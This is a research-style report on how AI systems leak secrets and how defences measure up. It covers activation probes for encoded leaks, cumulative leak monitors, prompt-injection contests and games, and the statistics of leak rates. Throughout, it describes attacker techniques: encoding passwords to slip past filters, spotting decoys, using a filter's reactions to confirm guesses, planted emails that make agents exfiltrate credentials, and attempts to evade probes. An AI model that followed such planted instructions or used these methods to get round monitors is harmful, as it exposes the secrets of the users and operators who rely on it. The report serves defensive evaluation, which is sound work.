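To train the probe, Revankar and colleagues recorded these numbers while a model wrote encoded and ordinary answers, then fitted a logistic regression to tell the two kinds apart. The probe gives each piece of text a score between 0 and 1 as the model writes it. It averages the scores over every five consecutive pieces and raises an alarm if any average passes 0.307, a threshold the researchers set using 500 ordinary answers.

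The probe can only work on a new encoding if different encodings change the internal state in similar ways. To check this, the researchers computed the average change for each encoding and compared the directions of these changes on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The scores fell between 0.32 and 0.64, so the directions were related but far from identical.

The common part also seems to help the model encode. When the researchers subtracted it from Qwen-7B's internal state during writing, correct encodings fell from ten out of ten to seven, while six harmless answers stayed coherent. The model can therefore encode largely without it, but the samples are tiny.

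In leave-one-encoding-out tests on eight models with up to 14 billion parameters, the probe's average AUC ranged from 0.975, on Mistral-7B, to 1.000. On Mistral-7B, the probe scored 1.000 on the Caesar cipher and hexadecimal but did worse on encodings that read like ordinary prose, scoring 0.892 on synonym choices, 0.873 on acrostics and 0.762 on narrative paraphrase. The researchers suggest that this model is in much the same state when it chooses words to carry a hidden meaning as when it chooses them normally. On the other seven models, the probe scored at least 0.997 on narrative paraphrase.

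### Innocent encoding tasks and false alarms

The harmless examples in those tests were ordinary answers that involved no encoding, so a probe could get a perfect AUC by detecting any encoding, whether or not it hid a secret. Revankar and colleagues checked for this with 46 innocent tasks, such as explaining base64 or writing acrostic poetry. The false-alarm rate was 0% on Qwen-7B, 18.8% on Mistral-7B and 100% on Microsoft's Phi-3.5, even though the probe's AUC on Phi-3.5 had been 1.000 for every held-out encoding.

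Revankar and colleagues report that adding 200 explanations of encodings to the examples used to set the threshold brought the rate on Mistral-7B below 5%. They think Phi-3.5 would need retraining or a more complex classifier, because its internal state hardly differs between explaining an encoding and using one on a secret.

Another test in the same paper casts some doubt on the 0% for Qwen-7B. Five explanations of encodings scored 0.72 on average, and five harmless writing tasks with formal constraints averaged 0.76. Both averages are far above the alarm threshold of 0.307 and close to the 0.81 for malicious encoding. Five examples of each kind are weak evidence, but the results are consistent with the researchers' view that the probe detects encoding in general and cannot reliably determine whether the content is secret.

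### From laboratory prompts to agents

The probe did somewhat worse in more realistic conditions. Revankar and colleagues used 1,266 planted instructions asking for encoded credentials and tested how well the probe distinguished the resulting outputs from 1,050 ordinary answers. The AUC was between 0.928 and 0.969 on three models and 0.640 on a fourth, Qwen-14B. That model had refused most of the requests, so most of the outputs counted as leaks contained no encoded credential. On the 35 outputs in which it did encode a credential, the AUC was 1.000.

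The researchers also gave a Qwen-7B agent five tools and tested it on 81 attacks and 45 harmless tasks. The agent refused 27 of the attacks, and the probe caught 31 of the 54 it complied with. The researchers attribute the misses mainly to attacks in which the agent had a program do the encoding. The model does no encoding itself in those cases, so its internal state contains little sign of the leak.

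A second reading of the agent's internal state, taken at the end of the request before the agent writes anything, caught 19 of the 23 attacks that the first method had missed. The score at that point was unusually low when the agent was about to hand a malicious encoding task to a tool, so the second alarm flagged low scores. Together, the two methods caught 50 of 54 attacks. At the threshold used, the second alarm also flagged about 10% of harmless tasks.

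An early version of this second method relied partly on a shortcut of the kind Fomin describes. On a set of 40 requests, the probe separated malicious from harmless ones perfectly even at the model's first step, where each piece of text is represented by a fixed list of numbers regardless of the words around it. It could do this because the two groups ended in different words. When the researchers gave all the requests the same ending, the AUC at that step fell to 0.5. In the later layers it still averaged 0.977, even after they also put credentials into the harmless prompts.

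### Attempts to evade the probe

An attacker who knows about the probe has to keep its score low and still get a secret that he can decode. Revankar and colleagues tried four ways of doing this:

- An automatic search with access to the model's internals looked for extra text that would lower the score when added to the request. Within 50 steps the score was below the threshold, but the model's output never contained a usable encoding.
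- They had the model write up to 50 answers to the same request and kept the one with the lowest score. None of the 120 trials at any setting produced an answer that was both decodable and undetected.
- They removed up to 84.7% of the variation associated with encoding from the recorded internal states. The probe still separated the two groups perfectly.
- They wrote requests in 24 styles, including role-play and worked examples, and tried each with five credentials. None of the 120 attempts got a correctly encoded secret past the probe.

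The last result is weaker than it sounds, because only six of the 120 attempts produced a correctly encoded secret. The probe caught all six, but a probe that missed one leak in three on average would still catch six in a row about 9% of the time.

The result also depends on the threshold. At a higher threshold of 0.405, meant to reduce false alarms on innocent encoding tasks, three of the six leaks got through. All three used URL encoding, which leaves letters and digits unchanged, so the credential was still in plain text and a matcher would have found it. This is a good reason to run a matcher alongside a probe.

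The automatic search has a similar weakness. It never had a working encoding, so it could not show whether lowering the score destroys one. Revankar and colleagues call their finding a regularity within the attacks they tried and do not claim that evasion is impossible. They did not try retraining the model to hide the pattern or having it reason at length before writing the encoded text.

### Detecting a leak before the model writes it

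A probe can also detect a problem before there is any output to check. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, read a model's internal state at the end of the prompt to detect that the model is about to use a credential. Reading the state at the credential itself would not work if the credential comes before the request, because these models process text from left to right, so the numbers computed there can't depend on later text.

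The method first computes the model's average state at each of its later layers over 500 harmless prompts. It then measures how far the current state lies from the average at each layer, and a small neural network turns these distances into a single score. On Qwen-7B, the AUC was 0.998, with false alarms on 1.5% of harmless prompts.

Four checks on the output text did worse than the probe in the same test. Searching for the exact credential reached an AUC of 0.73, searching for approximate matches 0.80, Llama Guard (a safety classifier from Meta) 0.85, and comparing texts by meaning 0.90. The text checks lost accuracy on several of the encodings, while the probe stayed accurate even though it had not been trained on any of them.

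Although the probe had achieved an AUC of 0.998, it detected only 88% of attacks in a further test on a mix of public attack prompts, at the same false-alarm rate of 1.5%. Combining it with the paper's other checks raised detection to 94% and false alarms to 1.8%.

Chauhan and Revankar describe these as controlled laboratory results and ask for independent replication. They used the credential's known position in each prompt to choose where to read the model's internal state. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which providers of commercial models generally don't give their customers. It does not cover credentials leaked through tool-call arguments, which Chauhan and Revankar call a severe blind spot because many agents use credentials there.

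Both authors also worked on *MIRAGE*, so the two papers do not confirm each other independently. The nearest outside evidence is from Fomin, who found that probes detected indirect attacks better than several text classifiers at the same false-alarm rate. That comparison tested malicious prompts, so it is not direct evidence about encoded leaks.

Other work suggests that scores will be lower in daily use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that a typing error strongly changes the model's internal state at the mistyped piece of text, but the effect fades quickly over the pieces that follow. A probe that reads only the end of a prompt could therefore be sensitive to an error there.

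### Keeping a running count of leakage

Chauhan and Revankar also built a monitor to catch secrets that leak a little at a time. It estimates how many bits each reply reveals and adds up the estimates over the conversation.

The estimate comes from a trained scoring model, which receives the reply, the conversation so far and 17 candidate secrets (one real and 16 decoys). The model divides probability among the candidates according to how well each fits the reply. If p is the probability it gives the real secret, the estimate is log₂(17p) bits.

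| Share of confidence on the real secret | Estimated leak |
|---|---|
| 1/17 (no better than the average decoy) | 0 bits |
| 2/17 | 1 bit |
| 1/2 | 3.1 bits |
| 1 (certain) | 4.1 bits |

The monitor starts removing suspicious parts of replies when the running total reaches 90% of a budget, and blocks replies when it reaches the full budget. In the main test, the budget was 10 bits. One reply can add at most 4.1 bits, so the total can't reach 10 before the third reply. If a model revealed the whole six-character code in one reply, the total would rise by only 4.1 bits, although the code contains 35.7. Other checks are meant to catch such leaks.

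One test of the monitor used 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each, in which four to eight turns leaked a little of the secret. The monitor detected 90% of these conversations, on average at the ninth turn, and blocked no harmless ones. Checks that judged each turn separately detected between 0% and 12%. In the conversations that the monitor missed, the leaks came early and the conversation ended before the total was high enough. An attacker could exploit this by keeping conversations short, because the total resets to zero with each new one.

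The monitor's total is an estimate and could be too low, because the formula comes from a method that gives a lower bound on the information revealed. Even if the count were exact, a 10-bit leak would narrow an attacker's search from 57 billion possible codes to about 55 million. Chauhan and Revankar say that the monitor does not enforce a hard limit, and that their test set is small and built in-house.

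### Private instructions requested in another format

The number of encoded leaks that reach an output check depends on how often the model produces them when asked. Sahu and colleagues ran tests with 46 private instructions and no output classifier. They also tried to reduce the leaks by rewriting the instructions.

The researchers had a reasoning model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, rewrite each instruction once, before use. It turned a general request for secrecy into explicit rules that forbid revealing any part of the secret, require refusal of any request that would expose it, and take priority over the user's requests. The rules don't name any encoding. The table shows the share of instructions that leaked before and after the rewriting, for the four models tested on all 46.

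| Model | Configuration-file format | Base64 | ROT13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.7% → 63.0% | 8.7% → 0% | 30.4% → 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.8% → 34.8% | 4.3% → 0% | 4.3% → 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.9% → 4.3% | 4.3% → 2.2% | 17.4% → 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.1% → 54.3% | 8.7% → 4.3% | 23.9% → 26.1% |

Rewriting the instructions helped Gemini 2.5 Flash a great deal and Llama 3 much less. GPT-4.1 mini still leaked 63% of its instructions in the configuration-file format, though a matcher could stop many of those leaks. The researchers sent the same requests before and after the rewriting, so the results don't show how well the new instructions would work against someone who adapted requests to them.

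Rahman and Kim found that whether such instructions work can depend on a single phrase. They told GPT-4o not to sign, encode, log or transmit the secret in any form, and the attack's success rate fell from 31.9% to zero in 120 trials. When they kept the list of forbidden actions but dropped the words "in any form", 39 of 80 attacks succeeded.

Sahu and colleagues' rates also depend on how they counted leaks. GPT-OSS-120B both wrote the new instructions and classified the replies used to measure how well they worked. People checked a random sample of its classifications, but the description of that check doesn't include how often they agreed. A reply counted as a leak if it disclosed any part of the instruction, even in paraphrase, so revealing a harmless rule counted as much as revealing a password.

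The paper's rates for whole classes of format are less reliable than its rates for single formats. It describes the class rates as averages, but GPT-4.1 mini's rate for character-level changes is 41.3%, while none of the four such formats listed exceeds 34.8%. For three of the other models, the class rate is exactly the average of the rates for the listed formats. The paper may have mixed two ways of counting, so its class rates are a poor basis for comparing models.

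### Why these rates cannot be ranked

In all these tests, a good result on one set of encodings or requests did not reliably predict the result on the next. The decoding guard went from catching everything to catching nothing, and DeBERTa went from near-perfect to worse than guessing. The activation probe was far more consistent, but it still had trouble with narrative paraphrase on one model and with innocent encoding tasks on two.

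The checks cannot be ranked by leak rate because their reported figures measure different things. The decoding guard's 33.3% is a share of attempts, the running count's 90% is a share of conversations, and the probe's 0.975 is a share of correctly ordered pairs. Converting one into another would require more data about the attacks and the threshold.

The rest of the system can change the result even when the measure is the same. Rahman and Kim tested Llama 3.1 8B with the same family of planted instructions in two agent programs. The attack succeeded in 62.5% of trials in one program and 21.2% in the other, a difference Rahman and Kim attribute to the software around the model. Similar attacks failed in all 48 valid trials on the ChatGPT website, although some had succeeded every time with GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. Rahman and Kim could not tell whether the website used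 a different model, a filter or stricter instructions.

A low leak rate can also mean that the attacks were weak. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks on two setups with an output filter. By leak rate alone, this filter looks far better than the decoding guard that let all the ROT13 secrets through. But when the researchers removed the filter from the setup that combined it with other defences, only 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak, so the filter had few leaks to stop in that setup. How strongly the result shows resistance to ROT13, or any other encoding, depends on how many of the 15,000 attacks used it.

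Comparisons within one study are more reliable when the checks faced the same attacks. For example, DeBERTa and the activation probe had the same encodings held out, so the probe's higher scores show that it generalised better in that test. Ranking checks from different studies would require running them all against the same attacks on the same system, with the same encodings held out and the same false-alarm rate.

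## What happens when people try to extract the secret

Most of the tests described so far used prepared requests and counted the leaks. A determined attacker reads each reply and uses it to adjust the next request. Attackers who do this have broken many defences that did well against prepared requests.

### Why a fixed list of attacks flatters a defence

Suppose a defence stops 990 of 1,000 recorded attacks, an attack success rate of 1%. An attacker who can see the replies has no reason to keep sending the 990 that fail. Once he finds one of the ten that work, he can send it every time, and near misses may show him how to write new attacks that work.

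People who build a defence can also read the recorded attacks and train a classifier on them or write rules for them. A good score then partly measures how well the defence covers those attacks, as it did for the decoding guard that failed on ROT13.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences with people and programs that adapted their attacks to each one. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against one model trained to resist known attacks, the success rate rose from 2% with a standard set of attacks to 96% with adapted ones. The results show that a fixed test can badly understate how often attacks succeed. They don't give a rate for a classifier that guards a password, because these defences aimed to stop harmful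 answers and planted instructions, not leaked secrets.

A fixed list of attacks also goes out of date. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) describes an online game in which players wrote instructions telling a model to say "access granted" only when given a secret code, then tried to break into one another's accounts. Players could see how the model replied to their attacks, and they copied good attacks that had been used against them. The game produced more than 563,000 attacks and 118,000 defences.

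At first, most players asked for access or for the code. Over nine weeks, more effective approaches spread and replaced one another. A test set collected in the first week would have contained few of the attacks that were common by the end. The defences were only instructions, with no output check, so the game is evidence about how attackers learn, not about how well classifiers work.

To spot leaks, Toyer and colleagues looked for replies that contained the code. They also looked for players who entered the right code immediately after a reply that didn't contain it, which can catch a hint or an encoding that nobody has thought to search for.

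### The 2024 contest

The contest that supplied this report's six-character code ran at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. It drew 163 registered teams, 39 of which submitted defences. The organisers accepted 44 defences, each protecting either OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Meta's Llama 2. A defence's Python filter received the true code and the whole conversation, so it could search for encoded copies. The instructions, the Python filter and the model filter were each limited to 512 characters, which ruled out elaborate filters.

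The usefulness test used questions from standard knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. The organisers set lenient thresholds and also held test conversations, to exclude defences that gave very short answers or stopped answering after a few messages.

A team started with 1,050 possible points for each defence and lost 50 for every scored chat. The attacks produced 137,063 chats, including practice ones. Debenedetti and colleagues counted 5,461 of these, or 4%, as successful, but attackers broke each of the 44 defences at least once.

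| What is counted | Successes | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats that yielded the code | 5,461 | 137,063 | 4% |
| Pairings of a team with a defence it attacked, where the team got the code | 610 | 1,186 | 51% |
| Attacking teams that broke at least one defence | 35 | 65 | 54% |
| Defences that at least one team broke | 44 | 44 | 100% |

All four rates come from the same chats. The rate per chat is low partly because attackers experiment. A team that gets the code on its 25th chat after 24 failures has a success rate of 4%. On average, a team held 116 chats with each defence it attacked.

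The 51% is the most relevant figure for an operator worried about one determined attacker. The 100% applies when dozens of teams are trying and only one has to succeed. The 4% mainly indicates how much work an attack takes.

The count of successful chats is slightly inaccurate, because a chat counted as successful only if the team submitted a correct guess from it. A team that extracted one character per chat got credit only for the last chat, and a team that extracted the code without submitting it got none. Debenedetti and colleagues found that both cases were rare in a sample. They could not easily correct the labels automatically, because attackers had often disguised the code to get it past the filters.

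Attackers succeeded more often in longer conversations. The published percentages imply a success rate of about 3% for chats with one message from the attacker and about 11% for chats with four to seven. Skill may explain some of this difference, since better attackers may also hold longer conversations. Still, a test that sends only single messages would miss the more successful kind of attack.

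### How attackers got past the filters

A team called WreckTheLine built one of the three prize-winning defences. Its filter removed the code when it appeared in plain text, base64, base32 or hexadecimal, and its instructions included five decoy codes. Attackers still extracted the real code, and the team concluded that checks for particular strings are easy to bypass. The filter could remove only the forms on its list, and attackers could use the practice chats to find one that wasn't.

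The other two winning teams also used decoys, but their filters changed capital letters as well. The code is case-sensitive, so if a filter puts a six-letter code in lower case, 64 versions remain possible, too many for ten guesses. Attackers got around this by having the model express the capitals in another form that survived the filter.

They also learned to recognise decoys, which stayed the same from one request to the next. WreckTheLine and another winning defence team also won prizes for their attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues report that teams often assumed, usually correctly, that others had built defences like their own.

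Six of the seven best defences protected Llama 2, even though GPT-3.5 was more capable and followed instructions better. One winning team's explanation was that GPT-3.5 leaked the secret less readily but could encode it in more complicated ways when it did. Llama 2 leaked the secret more readily but usually changed it only slightly, so a filter could still find it.

The contest's rates are hard to apply to current systems. The models in this contest, in *Tensor Trust*, and in the randomised trial described below all date from 2024 or earlier. A newer model may refuse more attacks, but it may also be better at encoding the secret when an attack works.

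### When a filter's reaction confirms a guess

As mentioned earlier, some contestants used a defence's reactions to check a candidate code without spending a guess.

This kind of check is almost useless for blind guessing, because there are 57 billion possible codes, but it becomes useful once the attacker has narrowed them down. Someone who knows the letters but not which ones are capitalized has at most 64 versions to try, and may be able to use the filter to identify the right one without using up any of the ten guesses. A limit on guesses therefore protects the code only if nothing else in the system reveals whether a guess is right.

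Two of the winning defences made this harder by treating decoys and the real code alike. When they detected any of these codes, one returned an empty reply and WreckTheLine's returned the user's own message. An attacker could tell from the reply that the filter had reacted, but not which code was real.

Some filters leaked much more by replacing individual characters that occurred in the code. Attackers could ask harmless questions, see which characters the filter had changed in the answers, and work out which ones the code contained. If all six characters are different, the attacker then only has to find their order. There are 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 possible orders, so the uncertainty falls from 35.7 bits to 9.5.

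Giving the same refusal for every block hides which rule caused it, but the attacker still learns that the system blocked something. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider how a filter affects the whole system as well as which outputs it stops.

### A randomised trial with a public game

The contest teams chose their own targets, so the defences didn't all face the same attackers. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) used random assignment in *Gandalf the Red* to make comparisons fairer. They worked at Lakera, which sells defences against such attacks and runs Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot.

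The trial ran in October and November 2024 and collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players in 36,286 sessions. A session is one player's attempt at one level, however many prompts it takes. The game randomly gave each player one of three models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4) and one of three assistants (an open-ended chatbot, a chatbot limited to one topic or a text summariser).

Players started with no defence and moved on to a short instruction to keep the password secret. Those who got past it faced three middle levels in random order:

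- a substring check, which blocked replies containing the password and requests containing certain words;
- a model as checker, which read each request and reply and judged whether the player had extracted the password;
- a strong prompt, which gave the assistant longer and more detailed instructions.

The last level combined all three.

Pfister and colleagues define two main measures. The Attacker Failure Rate is the share of attackers who never get the password, however many prompts they send. The Session Completion Rate is the share of legitimate users' sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. A defence that blocks every message would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

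To measure how the defences affected legitimate users, the researchers tested them on 1,000 ordinary chatbot requests and 60 borderline ones they had written to set off false alarms, such as questions about how a cipher works. The table shows the results for the open-ended chatbot on GPT-4.

| Defence | Attackers who failed | Average prompts per successful attacker | False alarms, ordinary requests | False alarms, borderline requests |
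|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 1.4 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Short instruction | 20% | 4.7 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Substring check | 43% | 16.4 | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| Model as checker | 39% | 13.9 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Strong prompt | 93% | 33.9 | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| All three combined | 78% | 86.6 | 1.9% | 26.3% |

Each request in this test was its own session, so the Session Completion Rate is 100% minus the false-alarm rate. For the combined defence, it was 98.1% on ordinary requests and 73.7% on borderline ones. Most false alarms came from the substring check, which blocked any request containing "password" or "secret". The test included so few borderline requests that the true rate of false alarms on them could plausibly be from about 16% to 40%.

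The Session Completion Rate counts only blocked messages, so it misses some drawbacks. The strong prompt also made the assistant's unblocked replies shorter and changed their content.

The strong prompt did not prevent accidental leaks either. The passwords were English words, and GPT-4 included the password in 5.0% of its replies to harmless requests under the strong prompt, compared with 1.8% with no defence. It used the word in ordinary sentences without saying that it was the password, so some of these cases may be coincidence. The substring check caught every case.

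The checker did worse than the researchers expected. Its instructions listed several encodings, including base64, reversed text and shifted alphabets, and gave worked examples. It did well on attacks that closely matched the examples but less well on unfamiliar ones, much like the trained classifiers described earlier. It was also the same model as the assistant it guarded, so an attack that worked on one was likely to work on the other. Pfister and colleagues caution against using these results to rank types of defence, because they put more work into the strong prompt than into the checker.

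Limiting what the assistant could do seemed to make the secret harder to extract. On GPT-4, players beat an average of 1.73 levels against the open-ended chatbot, 1.37 against the single-topic chatbot and 1.28 against the summariser.

### Who reached the last level

In the table, the strong prompt stopped 93% of attackers, but the combined defence, which added two checks to the same prompt, stopped only 78%. This is probably because different people attempted the two levels, since the extra checks are unlikely to have made the password easier to extract.

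Players could attempt the last level only after beating all three middle levels. With the open-ended chatbot, 24.4% of players got that far. They were more skilled or persistent than the rest, and they had already practised against each part of the combined defence. This is a selection effect, in which the rate changes because the group being measured has changed.

Pfister and colleagues report that 2.9% to 6.4% of those who played the last level beat it, depending on the assistant. These figures are hard to reconcile with the failure rates in the same paper. A failure rate of 78% means 22% of attackers succeeded. For the two restricted assistants, the failure rates imply success rates of 12% to 42%, depending on the model.

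The two sets of figures probably use different denominators. With the open-ended chatbot, 0.7% of all players beat the last level and 24.4% beat the middle ones, and 0.7 divided by 24.4 is 2.9%. So the lower figures may include people who reached the last level but left without sending a prompt.

| Group, for the open-ended chatbot | Share that beat the combined defence |
|---|---|
| All players | 0.7% |
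| Players who reached the last level | 2.9% |
| Recorded sessions at that level, by model | 0% to 22% |

The 0.7% includes people who lost interest during the first level, so it probably understates the risk from someone who badly wants a client's file. Such a person is more like the players who kept going, but those players knew a lot about the defence by the time they faced it, and an outsider might not.

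### Combining checks

The argument for layering defences is that different checks miss different attacks. To test this, Pfister and colleagues took the last prompt from sessions at the middle levels, discarded those that the short instruction alone could stop, and ran the rest against all three middle defences. Only 14.5% of these prompts were blocked by all three, so each defence caught attacks that others missed.

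Blocking a prompt whenever any of the three checks flagged it stopped 84% of these attacks, but let through only 62% of the borderline requests from legitimate users. When the researchers weighted security and usefulness equally, the best rule allowed prompts that only the substring check had flagged.

Nobody had written these recorded prompts to beat all three defences at once. Nasr and colleagues found that adapted attacks got past every detector they tested, even when they combined several. They still consider detectors worth having because detectors stop unsophisticated attackers.

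Live results from Gandalf's last level also suggest that layers slow attackers down without stopping all of them. On GPT-4 with the open-ended chatbot, successful attackers needed an average of 87 prompts against the combined defence and 34 against the strong prompt. The difference may understate the effect of the extra layers, because the players at the last level were more capable.

### Blocking the whole session

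Every failed prompt gives the operator another chance to notice the attack. An attacker whose final prompt gets past every check has often set off several alarms earlier. A system that counts these alarms can end the session before the successful prompt arrives, but one that checks each message separately doesn't use this history.

Pfister and colleagues tested whether ending a session after repeated alarms would stop attacks. They took sessions in which the player had found the password with a final prompt that none of the three defences caught, ran all the prompts from those sessions through the defences again, and counted the alarms. Ending a session after three alarms from the combined defence would have stopped 75% of these attacks.

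The cost depends on how often legitimate users set off false alarms. If each message has probability p of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that a session of L messages stays below three alarms is

(1 − p)ᴸ + Lp(1 − p)ᴸ⁻¹ + ½L(L − 1)p²(1 − p)ᴸ⁻².

The three terms are the chances of zero, one and two alarms. With the combined defence on GPT-4, p is 1.9% for ordinary requests, so the system would cut off about 0.6% of 20-message sessions. For borderline requests p is 26.3%, so it would cut off about 93% of sessions. The same rule could work well for a shop's assistant and be unusable on a computer-security help desk.

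The 75% is also probably too high for attackers who know about the rule. In the recorded sessions, an alarm only blocked the reply, so players had little reason to avoid one. With a limit in place, they could have sent fewer risky prompts or started a new session after two alarms. To stop them from starting over, the operator would have to recognise the same person across sessions.

### Attackers who never see a reply

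Session limits work poorly against attacks by third parties, because the planted instructions take effect in an innocent user's session. The attack may also need only one attempt, leaving no earlier failures to count.

Evertz and colleagues tested this kind of attack on ten agents built from open-weight models, using 20 combinations of tools and 14 attack strategies. Every agent leaked its secret to at least one strategy. Existing defences reduced the leaks but did not reliably prevent them.

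In a demonstration with email and cloud storage, a single planted email got two versions of Llama 3.1 to find a password in a stored document and send it to the attacker. It worked in 198 of 200 attempts, and the other two failed because the agent used a tool incorrectly. An attacker who can test his email on a copy of the agent beforehand doesn't need to see any replies from the real one.

The tools also made leaks more likely, even when nobody was attacking. Testing the model alone is therefore not enough to determine an agent's leak rate.

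Evertz and colleagues counted a leak only when the secret appeared character for character in the agent's output, so their leak rates are minimums. A defence that only made the agent write the password in a different form would have appeared to work.

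## Why a measured rate is not a guarantee

A measured leak rate is an average over one set of attacks on one version of a system, with a fixed number of tries. A guarantee has to hold for every attack the threat model allows. Even an accurate average can mislead an operator, because an attacker can try more often than the tester did, choose better attacks, or wait for the system to change.

### What the rate estimates

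*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that the tester has to define first. The definition specifies what counts as a success, the distribution of the attacker's goals, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's knowledge and resources. The tester also has to decide how to combine several tries at the same goal into one result.

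For the six-character code, the leak rate might be defined as the probability that a reader can work out the whole code from a reply. That probability would apply to a request drawn at random from a list of 500 and sent once to a particular model, behind a particular classifier with its threshold at 0.5. Counting partial leaks, allowing ten tries or replacing the model would each give a different probability, which the original test did not measure.

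### Sampling error and the meaning of zero leaks

Even for the probability that a test does measure, the observed rate depends partly on luck. Suppose a tester sees x leaks in n tries, an observed rate of p̂ = x/n. The 95% Wilson interval, which Rahman and Kim use for their results, is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If many testers repeated the test, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. In the earlier invented example, the classifier released 10 of 100 leaks at its middle threshold. The 95% interval for its miss rate runs from 5.5% to 17.4%, so the true rate could plausibly be about half or nearly twice the measured 10%.

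A simpler textbook interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), has zero width when a test finds no leaks, as if the tester had proved that the rate is zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. Rahman and Kim saw no leaks in 48 trials on the ChatGPT website, but their Wilson interval extends to 7.4%.

For zero leaks there is also an exact bound. If each try leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no leak in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

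p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a test of 100 tries finds no leaks, the true leak rate could still be as high as 2.95%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were any higher, a test of 100 tries would find no leaks less than 5% of the time.

A test of 100 tries with no leaks can't rule out a leak rate of 2.95%. At that rate, the same equation gives a 5% chance that the next 100 tries pass without a leak, and therefore a 95% chance of at least one leak.

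| Tries without a leak | Upper bound on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

When a test finds no leaks, the 95% upper confidence bound on the leak rate is about 3 divided by the number of tries, except in very small tests. Getting that bound below one in a million takes about three million tries with no leaks.

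A measured leak rate also depends on how a leak is defined. In *PRISM*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested a monitor that reads a model's word probabilities along with its text. Their system of four cooperating agents leaked a secret in 71.2% of 2,000 tasks without a defence and in none with the monitor. The exact upper bound on the leak rate with the monitor is 0.15%, but it applies only to tasks like these and to the paper's definition of a leak, which requires the secret itself to appear in the final output. The paper leaves encoded and fragmented leaks to future work, so its result does not show whether the monitor would stop leaks that use ROT13 or acrostics.

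The paper also gives the monitor a recall of 71.2%, which seems to be a share of all tasks, including the 28.8% that had no leak to catch. For eight of the nine defences in the comparison, the recall equals the undefended leak rate minus the defended one. Recall normally means the share of leaks that a check catches, but by that definition the monitor would have missed 28.8% of leaks, which contradicts the reported leak rate of zero.

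### How many separate tests there really were

Both formulas assume that tries are independent, but repeated tries of the same request often aren't. Suppose a tester sends 20 requests 50 times each. Two of them leak every time and the other 18 never do, for 100 leaks in 1,000 tries. Treating these as 1,000 independent tries gives an interval of 8.3% to 12.0%. But each request gave the same result every time, so the repeats added no information. The interval should be based on 2 leaks in 20 requests, which gives 2.8% to 30.1%.

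The narrow interval is right for a tester who cares only about those 20 requests, and the wide one is right for somebody who wants to know about similar requests that the test left out. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards institute, makes this distinction for AI tests in general, separating a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions.

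Rahman and Kim wrote 13 new framings of a request for the secret, tried each ten times on GPT-4o and saw no leaks. Their upper limit on the leak rate is 2.9%, which treats the 130 tries as independent. If each framing counts as a single trial, the exact upper bound is 20.6%, so as many as one in five framings of this kind might work.

### Repeated tries

An attacker needs only one success. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

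1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Leak rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 300 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 25.9% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 95.1% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An attacker with 300 independent tries has a 95% chance of getting past a defence that stops 99% of tries. Cutting a low leak rate to a tenth means the attacker needs about ten times as many tries for the same chance of success. That helps if tries are slow or expensive, but it makes little difference if the attacker can run a program that sends requests all night.

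### When the tries are not independent

Suppose an attacker has 100 wordings of a request. One always works and the other 99 never do, so the average success rate is 1%. If he picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times, his chance of success is still 1%. If he sends each wording once, he is certain to succeed. The formula for 100 independent tries, 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, gives 63%, which is wrong in both cases.

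Repetition helps less than the formula predicts when some requests are much stronger than others, because a weak request is still unlikely to succeed when repeated. The 2024 contest results fit this pattern. If every pairing of team and defence had involved 116 independent chats, each with a 4% chance of success, about 99% of the pairings would have ended in success. Only 51% did, because the successes were concentrated in some pairings and some teams gave up early.

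Trying different wordings has the opposite effect. For the page whose five versions averaged 52%, Rahman and Kim calculated an 82% chance that at least one of two randomly chosen versions would work, and a 96% chance with three. The independence formula, starting from 52%, gives only 77% and 89%.

The published figures are consistent with five versions that have success rates of 100%, 100%, 60%, 0% and 0%. An attacker who tries three of them at random can fail only if he picks the 60% version and both 0% versions, which is one of ten possible choices, and the 60% version also fails. The chance of that is 1/10 × 40% = 4%, so his chance of success is 96%.

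| Tries | Repeating one random version | Independence formula | Different versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| 2 | 57% | 77% | 82% |
| 3 | 59% | 89% | 96% |

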